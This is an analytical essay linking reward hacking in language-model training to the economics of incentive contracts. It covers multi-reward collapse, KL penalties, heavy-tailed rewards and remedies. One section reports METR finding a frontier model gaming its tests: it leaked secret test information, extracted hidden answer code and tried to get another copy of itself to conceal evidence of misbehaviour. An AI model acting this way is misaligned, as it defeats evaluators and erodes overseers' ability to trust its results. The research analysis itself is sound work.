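Adding a missing quality to the reward can make matters worse. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, on mathematics and programming, with one reward for a correct answer and a second for something easier. On one problem, which asked for the remainder when a large power is divided by 21, a model trained for correctness alone worked through the steps in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4. A model that also earned a reward for staying under 200 tokens gave only a wrong answer, 1.

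The table shows the share of new problems that a model solved at least once in four attempts. Each cell gives the smaller model's result first and the larger model's second.

| Second reward | Before training | Correctness only | Both rewards, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under 200 tokens | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.48 / 0.63 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
| Negative final answer | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.48 / 0.63 | 0.03 / 0.04 |
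| Program runs within 60 ms | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.59 | 0.10 / 0.35 |
| Program exits within 3 ms | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.59 | 0.00 / 0.11 |

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a choice between two strategies. Suppose that guessing always produces a brief answer and is right 10% of the time, while working the problem out is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. If an answer earns one point for being correct and one for being brief, guessing earns 1.1 points on average and working the problem out earns 1.01. A model that maximizes the total will guess, even if the designer cares about correctness nine times as much as brevity. Both points count equally, but the point for brevity is easier to get. In Holmström and Milgrom's case of perfect substitutes, equal pay rates kept an agent willing to do both tasks because an hour spent on either task raised its measure by the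 same amount.

This resembles effort substitution, except that the neglected task is measured and rewarded. The measure's deliberate flaw is that it rewards negative answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative.

Reducing the weight on the second reward, as an economist might suggest, prevented the collapse into negative answers only in the larger model. With a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness, that model solved 0.62 of the problems. The smaller model still collapsed at every weight the researchers tried, only later. The training method is partly responsible. It scores several answers to the same problem and divides the differences between the scores by their spread. If none of the answers is correct, only the second reward distinguishes them, and the division cancels its weight, so the agent receives a strong incentive even though the principal set a weak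 one.

Rewards for calibration can have a similar effect. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to be both correct and well calibrated. Calibration was measured by the Brier score, the gap between stated confidence and results, which is perfect for a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence. Accuracy peaked at about step 400 and then fell, while the Brier score kept improving.

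Li and colleagues' mathematics runs were more encouraging: models trained on correctness alone became more accurate, and their answers also got shorter. The average length fell from 479 tokens to 328 in the smaller model and from 497 to 310 in the larger. Brevity was not explicitly rewarded, but if the runs cut off long answers, as is common, training may have rewarded it indirectly.

### Cheating by a frontier model

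Most of these experiments used small models and rewards designed to fail. But in June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found reward hacking in a leading commercial system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids.

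| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks are reliable, and discarding attempts left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The 24-fold difference reflects how much the estimate depends on the treatment of cheating, not how often the model cheated. METR also cautions that the prompts and the wording of instructions can affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI had to approve the report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

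In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This goes further than writing answers that a reward model scores highly. The model obtained secret information about the test, much as a teacher might steal a test paper, but METR doesn't describe it altering the score itself in these examples. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR came closer to interference, because they included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

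The tests did cover the work METR wanted done, but the model found another way to pass them, so none of this is effort substitution in the usual sense. The economics of manipulation is more relevant, since it predicts more cheating when honest work brings less reward. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, report something similar in three open models given difficult or impossible programming tasks. They identified a pattern of internal activity that tracks how badly a task is going, and it grew stronger over the steps before a model cheated. Moderately suppressing the pattern made one model cheat less. In another, the pattern was just as strong when the model failed honestly, so it alone doesn't explain cheating.

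METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was open enough to detect. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it. Detected cheating is itself a proxy for actual cheating, so a developer who trained models to reduce it could not be sure whether they had become more honest or better at avoiding detection.

### How often did anything reach an extreme?

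Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that every unmeasured attribute ends at its floor. Some results look like this, such as OpenAI's boat, which stopped racing altogether, and Pan and colleagues' car, which stood still on the ramp. In Li and colleagues' runs, almost every answer became negative and almost no problem got solved, but the theorem doesn't apply to these runs because it covers only omitted attributes and they rewarded correctness explicitly. When researchers tracked a quality that the reward left out, it more often got somewhat worse, stayed about the same or improved. The extremes came mostly from simple simulated worlds and from rewards that a system could easily collect without doing the task.

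The milder results don't refute the theorem, which assumes that optimization runs to completion and that every attribute draws on a common resource. Sahoo stopped after 750 steps and penalized departures from the original model, and agreeing with a user's mistake doesn't obviously use up a resource that calibration depends on. The theorem therefore doesn't reliably predict how much damage an ordinary training run will do.

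Whether a collapse counts as reward hacking can depend on what the trained model is compared with. Li and colleagues' larger model, trained to be correct and brief, ended up guessing in nine tokens, yet it solved 22% of the problems, up from 8% before training. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares a system with its starting point, so it would not count this as reward hacking. Training on correctness alone reaches 63%, and a designer who knew this would probably consider the result reward hacking.

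A true score that rises and then falls is also weak evidence for any particular theory, because several mechanisms can produce that pattern. It occurs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model when resources run short, and in Karwowski and colleagues' geometric account when the optimization path meets a boundary. Li and colleagues' choice between two strategies produces it with no attribute omitted. In the study of reasoning length, accuracy itself rises and then falls as answers get longer. Random error alone is easier to rule out as the cause, because Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold score keeps rising with the proxy.

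An experiment could separate effort substitution from exploitation of errors by changing one thing at a time. For example, Lamparth and colleagues' model could be allowed to reason privately at any length and be penalized only for the length of its final answer. If its accuracy on trivia recovered, the earlier loss probably came from competition for words. If accuracy recovered only with a more accurate reward model, the more likely cause would be errors in the measure. Gao and colleagues made the second kind of change when they enlarged the proxy, and the peak moved, but none of the experiments described here made both changes.

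## Remedies when the measure cannot be completed

If such an experiment traced the damage to errors in a reward model, the designer could try to train a better one. But many things that people value have no better measure, so she has to work with the one she has. Economists have developed several ways for a principal to do this, and AI researchers have proposed remedies that resemble most of them, usually without drawing on the economics.

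### Weaker incentives

A fixed wage, the simplest economic remedy, can be the best contract when an agent would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. The closest remedy in AI is to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. The designer can stop training early, or she can penalize the model for departing from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this stage of training. The model then maximizes

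average reward − β × KL divergence,

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much its answers differ from the reference model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the most popular restraint of its kind and reports that most systems trained on human feedback use it as of 2026.

Under this penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes 1/β the incentive strength. When β is large, the model hardly changes, just as a teacher with a tiny bonus hardly changes her lessons. Multiplying every reward by 10 now changes the best policy, because the penalty stays the same size.

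Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's main purpose in reinforcement learning is to keep a model near the kind of answers on which its reward model was trained, where the reward model's errors should be small. The penalty resembles a weak bonus, but nobody seems to have derived it from one. Laidlaw and colleagues' rule comes closest to the economists' formula. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it as a penalty of strength σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward and ρ is its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. The strength is 0.6σ when ρ is 0.8 and rises to 0.95σ when ρ is 0.3. Under the economists' formula, restraint should also increase as the measure gets worse, but its σ² covers only noise, whereas a low correlation can also come from distortion.

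A flat wage relies on the agent's existing habits, and so does a penalty for change. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the rewards equal those values and the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the trained model still gives the left-leaning response 77% of the time, for an average value of 1.23. If the designer instead sets the rewards at 0 for the left-leaning response and 3 for the neutral one, the model gives the neutral response more often than the left-leaning one, and the average value rises to 1.69.

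Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards must lie between 0 and some cap, the designer should give the full cap to every answer whose value is above a threshold and nothing to those below it. The threshold equals the average value of the trained model's answers. Like Holmström and Milgrom's principal, the designer chooses the reward based on the behaviour it will produce, and the reward need not equal the value of the task. Wang and colleagues describe their model as "conceptually related to contract design" but don't explicitly use that field's tools. Their theorem also assumes that the user's learned values are correct, so it corrects for undesirable tendencies in the reference model but not for errors in the measure.

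### When a penalty for change fails

Kwa and colleagues asked whether the KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward. The answer depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy achieves an average reward as high as we like with a KL divergence from that model as close to zero as we like.

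Suppose, for example, that the reference model's chance of earning a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead raises the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 15, but at a divergence of only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of at least 12.

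If those very high rewards are errors, the model delivers almost exactly the same true value as before, because it behaves differently in only one answer in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With a fixed β, the researchers think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together. They worry more about training runs that adjust β to hold the divergence at a target.

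The penalty works well if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Reward is value plus error, so e^(reward/β) is the product of a value factor and an error factor. Because the errors are independent of value, the error factor doesn't affect how value shifts. This argument replaces the printed proof, which appears to assume its conclusion. For example, if value and error are both normally distributed and value has a variance of 1, the best policy raises average value by 1/β, however large the errors are.

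Independence is a demanding assumption. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true value follows a normal distribution around 0. The proxy has random errors with a variance of 4 for answers worth between −1 and 1, and no errors for other answers, so it is right on average at every level of value. Yet a designer who accepts only answers with very high proxy scores will get mostly mediocre answers with large errors in their favor, because excellent answers are much rarer than these. Kwa and colleagues state that the average value of accepted answers returns to 0 as she raises her standard. It should instead approach 1, because answers worth nearly 1 need slightly smaller errors to be accepted, but under independence it could grow without limit.

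Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The scores these models gave to 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search for strings of text that the larger model overrated found none that would raise the average reward much at a small divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise it by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13. These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true scores fall as training continued. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because errors and true value depend on each other. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

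A later remedy, from *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and is more sensitive to large changes in probability. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the jackpots above 1,000 and 18.4 for those above a million, so it grows as the policy aims for rarer jackpots. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on this divergence also limits the gain in reward. That class doesn't include the 1/t³ tail, but at order 2 a finite variance is enough for the gain to be limited. Picking the best of n answers is safe in the same sense, because the reward then grows only like a power of log n.

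Both guarantees concern only the proxy reward. Even if that reward can't grow without bound, a model may still lose true value, as the timetable program did while its score rose steadily. The supporting experiments partly used artificial rewards, because Zhang and colleagues found that common reward models looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They made the tails heavier by raising scores to powers as high as the tenth. With these heavier tails, scores from the proxy and a stronger reward model rose together more consistently under the higher-order penalties than under KL.

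*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a proxy but does not repair it. It adds that some recent large training runs omit the penalty, including one that used rule-based rewards to improve reasoning. Early stopping has the same limitation, and the designer must also know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had a gold model to compare with, and the stopping rule based on angles requires a bound on how wrong the proxy is. A fixed wage requires no stopping point because it gives the agent no reason to chase the measure.

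### Forbidden activities

An employer who can't reward a task well can still make the alternatives less tempting. Holmström and Milgrom study an agent who divides his time between his employer's work and private activities, such as personal phone calls. They assume the employer can ban an activity but can't easily limit it, since a ban on personal calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of the day.

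Each hour of work is worth p to the employer and earns the agent *a*. An activity k gives him a benefit of v_k(t_k) if he spends t_k hours on it. He keeps adding hours until the last one is worth *a*, because that is what he would have earned by working:

v_k′(t_k) = *a*.

The agent's total hours depend on *a* but not on which activities the employer allows, so banning an activity moves all its hours into work. The employer gains p for each of those hours but has to raise the agent's salary to compensate him for the lost benefit, v_k(t_k). She should therefore allow the activity only if v_k(t_k) is greater than p × t_k.

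Suppose v(t) = 2√t and p = 1. The agent's condition becomes 1/√t = *a*, so he spends 1/*a*² hours on the activity and gets a benefit of 2/*a*. The same hours at work would be worth 1/*a*². The employer should allow the activity if 2/*a* > 1/*a*², which means *a* > 0.5.

| Incentive strength *a* | Hours on the activity | Benefit to the agent | Value of those hours at work | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
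| 0.4 | 6.25 | 5 | 6.25 | Ban |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 2.5 | 1.56 | Allow |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Allow |

When *a* = 1, the agent bears the full cost of leaving his work, so the employer can trust him to choose his hours. When *a* = 0.4, he bears less than half of that cost and stays on the phone too long. Proposition 3 is that the employer should allow the agent more freedom the more strongly she rewards the main job.

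The proposition also implies that the value of an activity is a poor guide to whether the employer should ban it. If v(t) = ct^b, with b between 0 and 1, she should allow the activity only when *a* > bp. This rule depends on b because the agent is tempted to overdo an activity whose returns fall slowly. It doesn't depend on c, so it stays the same even if the activity is ten times as valuable.

Proposition 4 implies that the employer should lower the bonus *a* and ban more private activities as the measure gets noisier or the agent more averse to risk. Suppose the agent's cost is half the square of his total hours beyond 5, and his only private activity is worth 2√t to him for t hours. If rσ² is 4, the best contract sets *a* at 0.66 and allows the activity. If rσ² is 6, it sets *a* at 0.14 and bans the activity. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a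 sensible response to work that is hard to measure. A salesperson can be allowed personal calls because her commission gives her a reason to return to work, which a clerk on a fixed wage lacks.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose restricting outcomes instead of activities. Their robot must keep every attribute the proxy omits at its initial level while it improves the others. If the proxy values those other attributes exactly as the person does when the omitted ones are at their initial levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value (Proposition 2), because the omitted attributes cannot change.

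In the timetable example, suppose tested skills start at −1 and untested skills at 0.5, so half a unit of hours is wasted. The program can raise tested skills to −0.5, which improves the true objective from −3.32 to −2.26. Then it has to stop, although moving some hours away from untested skills would raise the objective to −2. If the program starts with no wasted hours, it can't do anything.

This restriction is much harder to enforce than a ban on phone calls because the robot has to preserve attributes that the person never listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. They credit the idea to AI research on impact avoidance, which tries to limit a system's overall effect on the world, so here too the economics is only a parallel. Denying an AI agent internet access is closer to the restrictions an employer imposes. A rough rule for such decisions, based on Proposition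 3, is that the less a system's reward reflects the work people want, the fewer other things it should be able to do.

### Ownership and divided jobs

Suppose a driver makes deliveries, which a company can count, and looks after a truck, whose condition nobody can value reliably. Under Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 2, the best way to pay him depends on who owns the truck. If the company owns it, the company should pay a fixed wage, provided that he would do enough work without a bonus. If the driver owns it, he bears any loss in its value, so the company can pay him well for deliveries without encouraging him to neglect the truck. The company also needs to pay him well for deliveries because he would otherwise spend too much time on the truck.

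In the earlier example, the results are worth 2√t₁ + 2√t₂ and the agent willingly works for one unit of time. Employing the driver at a fixed wage gives a surplus of 2.83. If he instead owns the truck and keeps the full value of his deliveries, he does one unit of each task, and the surplus is 3.5 minus the cost of the risk he now bears. Ownership is better if the risk costs less than 0.67, so employment is more likely to be better when there is more noise or the driver is more averse to risk.

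Holmström and Milgrom find a similar contrast in fast food. When the paper appeared, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profits. The two kinds of restaurant were otherwise very similar.

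AI training has no real counterpart to asset ownership. Ownership works as a remedy because the owner gains or loses with the asset's value even if nobody measures it. A training program can give a model only the rewards the program computes, so it can't pass on value that nobody has measured.

Dividing the job between agents is more promising. In Propositions 5 and 6, Holmström and Milgrom consider two identical agents who share many small tasks. The principal should never make both responsible for the same task, because each would then bear the risk in its measure. If she wants one agent to work more than the other, she should give that agent the easily measured tasks and the other agent the rest. The first agent can then have strong incentives, since he has no hard-to-measure work to neglect. For example, a school might pay one teacher a bonus for drilling basic skills and another a flat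 salary for running debates.

The argument about shared responsibility doesn't carry over to AI systems that are indifferent to risk, but the argument for separating tasks does. A developer could train one model heavily on programming problems with automatic tests and use another, less heavily trained model to give advice. The second model would rely on the good behavior it already had, as the debate teacher relies on hers. Li and colleagues cite a method that separates tasks within the measure by training a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, then optimizing only quality. None of this requires the economic theory. Holmström and Milgrom's main caveat is that tasks can't always be separated, as with output and quality in a factory. The same is true in AI, where a developer can't have one model make an answer short and another make the same answer correct.

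### Objectives that people revise

Employers can leave some decisions until later. A supervisor can judge a year's work as a whole before deciding on a raise, and the parties to a contract can renegotiate it if it turns out badly. Holmström and Milgrom's model includes neither, but in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment a discretionary bonus worked better than a piece rate.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an AI version in which the person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can then replace the proxy or switch the robot off. They mention economists' work on incomplete contracts as a parallel to their problem, but credit the remedy to AI research on interactive reward learning.

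Revising the proxy isn't enough if the robot can behave in any way that raises it. Between two reviews, the robot could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. This is why, by Proposition 3 above, an owner who must guard against the worst should switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it never changes an attribute more than its gain requires. The timetable program, for example, may cut debating hours only if it uses them for test practice.

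By Theorem 3, the person should include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the value of the last unit of resources spent on them. Close to the starting point, any increase in this proxy also increases true value, because resources move from where they matter less to where they matter more. In Proposition 4, she repeats the procedure at each review. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot moves slowly enough to stay within the safe region until the next review and the proxy can single out the most sensitive attributes.

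Suppose the timetable program starts with tested skills at −1 and untested skills at 1, and the district reviews it after every half unit of change. The true objective is more sensitive to tested skills, so the proxy consists of those. After two intervals, both skills are at 0 and the objective is equally sensitive to each, and the district switches the program off at the best possible state. If the program instead moves three units between reviews, tested skills are at 2 and untested skills at −2 by the first review, and the true objective has fallen from −3.09 to −7.52. Switching the proxy to untested skills then returns the program to its starting point by the next review, and the cycle repeats.

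By Proposition 5, combining regular reviews with the restriction on unmentioned attributes reaches the best possible state. At each review, the proxy covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. Suppose the district cares about three skills, at −2, 0.5 and 1.5, with the same kind of objective as before. The program first evens out the −2 and the 1.5, which improves the objective from −8.22 to −3.17. Evening out the 0.5 with one of the other two then raises it to −3.05, and further rounds approach the ideal value of −3.

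The person in this procedure can't put every attribute into a proxy, but she must be able to see all of them at each review and rank them by sensitivity. Discretionary bonuses require similar knowledge; Fehr and Schmidt's principals could observe both kinds of effort. Revision therefore helps with things that people can recognize but can't write into a contract or a reward, but not with harm that the reviewer can't see. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it also requires the robot not to interfere with the reviews.

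### More measures

A designer who can't complete the measure may still be able to add to it. In Baker's example, an hour of arithmetic raised the test score by two points and an hour of writing raised it by one, but the district valued the hour of arithmetic at 1 and the hour of writing at 2. Suppose the district adds an essay grade that rises by one point per hour of writing. A bonus of 0.5 per test point and 1.5 per essay point then pays the teacher for each hour exactly what that hour is worth to the district, which raises the surplus from 1.6 to its maximum of 2.5.

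If the district instead adds an arithmetic quiz that rises by one point per hour, and pays 0.8 per point on both measures, the surplus falls to 0.8. The principal in an economic model would avoid this by giving the quiz a weight of zero, so in theory an extra measure that costs nothing can't hurt her. But a designer who doesn't know the right weights can make the outcome worse by adding a measure.

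Using several copies of the same measure helps less. Developers sometimes train a group of reward models and combine their scores, which averages out independent errors. Li and colleagues note that this reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because the models can share systematic errors. In Baker's terms, combining the models makes the measure more precise but doesn't change the angle between the measure and the true objective.

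Some methods for handling an uncertain reward also subtract something for the uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a reward of

μ − σ²/(2β)

for an answer whose estimated reward has an average of μ and a variance of σ², if the uncertainty is normally distributed. With β = 0.5, an answer with an average of 2 and a variance of 1 scores 1, and loses to one with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.1, which scores 1.4. This is the formula for the teacher's risk cost with 1/β in place of her risk aversion. The two share their mathematics, an exponential function averaged over a normal distribution, but no one here needs compensation for bearing risk. The deduction also can't detect an error that every reward model makes with confidence.

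Adding a different reward can do harm even when it is legitimate. Li and colleagues prove this for a simplified model of training with two rewards, in which guessing always earns the easier one. If the designer gives equal credit for either reward, training leads to guessing from any starting point, as long as careful work sometimes fails and the two rewards don't always come together. They propose crediting the easier reward only when the answer also earns the main one. In the earlier example, adding the two rewards gave guessing 1.1 points and careful work 1.01. Under the new rule, guessing earns 0.2, because it is right 10% of the time, and careful work still earns 1.01.

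In practice, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with the rule and a reward for brevity solved 58% of problems at least once in four attempts, compared with 22% when the rewards were simply added. Its answers were 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Li and colleagues compare their method with other work on multiple rewards in AI, but it also resembles a factory paying a piece rate only for items that pass inspection.

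This remedy requires a reliable measure of the main task, and someone has to decide which task is the main one. Li and colleagues automate the decision by training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least, on the theory that shortcuts cause large changes. The method picked the correctness reward in every setting they tried. It might choose badly if the main task required the model to learn something really new.

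The same problem could arise with rubrics, lists of criteria that a grader scores separately. Developers use them to reward work that has no single correct answer. If a rubric gives equal credit for a polite tone and a sound argument, and the model can't reliably produce both, it may learn to favor politeness because that is easier. Li and colleagues mention a method that drops rubric items at random during training. If every item is equally likely to be dropped, this doesn't change which answer scores highest on average, although it could affect the course of training. Crediting the tone only when the argument is sound would change the incentive, but the grader would then have to recognize a sound argument.

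## What the economics added beyond Goodhart's law

The AI remedies for a poor reward resemble the economists' remedies for a poor performance measure, but that doesn't show that AI researchers learned from economists. Papers that discuss both subjects are better evidence, because we can check which economic ideas they use and how.

### From teachers to self-driving cars

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the multitask model to reward design. They argue that an AI system's goal can conflict with its designer's, as an employee's can with an employer's, because the system pursues the goal as written. Wherever that differs from what the designer wants, each may do well by its own standard at the other's expense. This is their answer to the objection that an employee has her own interests and must be paid to put her employer's first, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in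 principle the two share it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the 1991 model in only a few paragraphs, without equations. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task, but the robot also has to avoid hurting people in the break room. Designers of self-driving cars know from the start that driving involves several tasks. They can reward a car reasonably well for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may need to reward fast arrival less than they could. In some cases, they should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

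The driving advice depends on what is wrong with the reward for cooperation. If it captures only half the value of cooperative driving, the designer can restore the balance by either halving the weight on speed or doubling the weight on cooperation. If the reward for cooperation is merely noisy, the weights need no adjustment for a car that maximizes its average reward, though they would for a worker who dislikes risk. If nothing rewards cooperation, a smaller reward for speed may change nothing, because a pure maximizer behaves the same whatever the size of its reward. The designer would have to drop the reward for speed or restrain the car in some other way.

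Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also look for an AI equivalent of ownership, which economists recommend when an agent's most important decisions can't be measured. Their example is a system that tags photographs for a social network. Google's software had labelled Black people as gorillas, an error that probably hurt the company with users, advertisers and potential employees. They ask whether a designer should reward such a system for the network's size, advertising revenue and success in hiring, as well as its tags. This would broaden the measure, but it isn't ownership. One bad tag hardly changes a company's revenue, and the system still wouldn't be rewarded for value that nobody measured.

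Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the multitask model less important than a lesson from contract law, which is that outside norms fill the gaps in contracts. Amodei and colleagues had described a robot that learns to carry boxes across a room and knocks over a vase that later appears in its path, because its reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase even though her contract doesn't mention it, because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such norms. They don't want designers to write one community's norms into the system, because whether to spare the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, breaking the vase may be the right choice.

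### Who cited whom

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing an incomplete proxy can cause unlimited loss. They cited the paper on incomplete contracts, which Hadfield-Menell had coauthored. They also cited Kerr's 1975 article, for the point that small changes in incentives can have perverse results, and several economists on why contracts are incomplete. They did not cite Holmström and Milgrom or Baker.

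Hadfield-Menell had already written about the 1991 model, so he knew of it. The paper probably doesn't cite it because the theorem didn't need it. The proof combines a compactness condition with the robot's ability to trade something its objective ignores for something its objective rewards, and it uses nothing from the theory of incentive pay. The economics may still have influenced the choice of question, since the abstract describes the paper's own model as an "incomplete principal-agent problem". The reference list can't settle this, because it shows only acknowledged influences.

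The rest of the citation record is patchy. Karwowski et al. and Laidlaw et al. used quantities closely related to Baker's angle without citing him. Wang and Huang (2026) applied the multitask model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They cite Baker as well as Holmström and Milgrom, but not Kerr, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, or Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. So researchers have brought the model into AI at least twice, the second time without citing the first.

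### A direct application of the 1991 model

Wang and Huang claim that reward hacking follows from axioms that no alignment researcher should deny:

1. The quality of an answer has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
2. The evaluation covers only some of these qualities.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited resources, such as computation.
5. The number of qualities grows with the number of pairs of tools the agent can combine.

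The first four are enough for their main result. The designer gives each quality a true weight wᵢ, and more effort on a quality improves it at a diminishing rate. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort according to its effective weights,

vᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality the evaluation covers, and

vᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for any other quality.

Here rᵢ is the weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. 1 − λ is how far the agent has adopted the designer's objective, and its role is similar to that of the work Holmström and Milgrom's contractor does without a bonus.

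According to Proposition 1, the agent puts less than the ideal effort into the qualities that the evaluation omits, and the designer loses value as a result. The evaluation adds weight to only some qualities, so the agent shifts effort to those from the others. However, if the ideal effort on an omitted quality is zero, the agent may spend exactly that, and nobody loses.

The model has a more striking implication that Wang and Huang don't mention. Suppose there are two qualities, each worth 2√effort, and the agent has one unit of effort. The evaluation covers only the first quality, and λ is 0.5.

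| Evaluation weight r₁ | Effort on first quality | Effort on second quality | Share of best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 86% |

In the home contractor example, the best evaluation is none at all, and the contractor gets a fixed wage. Wang and Huang assume that every evaluation weight is positive, so they never consider having no evaluation. They advise developers to evaluate more qualities and to train agents to adopt the designer's objective more fully. Their model can't explain why anyone would use an incomplete evaluation, because the agent already works as hard as it can and cares about the right things.

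### The distortion index

Wang and Huang argue that AI offers an advantage the original theory lacked. An employer can't look inside a performance measure to see how it responds to each kind of effort, but a developer can examine a reward model. They therefore propose a distortion index for each quality,

Dᵢ = vᵢ/wᵢ,

which a developer could calculate before releasing a system. If the index is the same for every quality, the agent's priorities are in the right proportions. In the example above, the share of value in the last column equals the cosine of the angle between the true and effective weights, so the index breaks Baker's angle down by task.

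Corollary 1 is false. It states that if effort is equally productive for every quality, the agent puts more effort into qualities with a higher index. Suppose accuracy has a true weight of 10 and formatting a true weight of 1. The evaluation covers only formatting, with a weight of 1, and λ is again 0.5. The effective weights are then 5 for accuracy and 1 for formatting, so the indices are 0.5 and 1. By the corollary, formatting should get more effort, but under the square-root formula the agent puts 25 times as much into accuracy. The proof correctly shows that effort rises with the effective weight. It then replaces the effective weight with the index by treating the true weight as the same for every quality, which the assumptions don't require.

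The corollary also states that an evaluated quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. This claim is false even when the true weights are equal. In the example with two equally valuable qualities, an evaluation weight of 0.8 gives the first quality an index of 0.9. The agent puts 0.76 of its effort into that quality, above the ideal of 0.5, because the other quality's index is only 0.5. The agent's total effort is fixed, so how it splits that effort depends only on how the qualities compare.

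A weaker version of the corollary is true. With the square-root formula, the index correctly ranks qualities by the ratio of actual effort to ideal effort. In the accuracy example, the ideal is 100 times as much effort on accuracy as on formatting, so 25 times as much still leaves accuracy neglected. A developer could use the index to decide which qualities to check first, but not to predict where most of the effort will go.

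Calculating it would also be harder than Wang and Huang suggest. They propose automatic differentiation, which finds how a reward model's score responds to small changes in its input. But the inputs are words, and differentiating with respect to accuracy requires some way of measuring it. Their alternative, comparing the scores of answers that differ in one quality, is more practical. But Lamparth and colleagues found that some shifts appear only in answers a model writes after training, so testing existing answers could miss them.

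### More tools and less coverage

Wang and Huang also claim that the problem grows without limit as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality (did the agent use it correctly?), and so does each pair of tools that interact (did it pass the right result from one to the other?). With T tools and a share α of pairs interacting, there are at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

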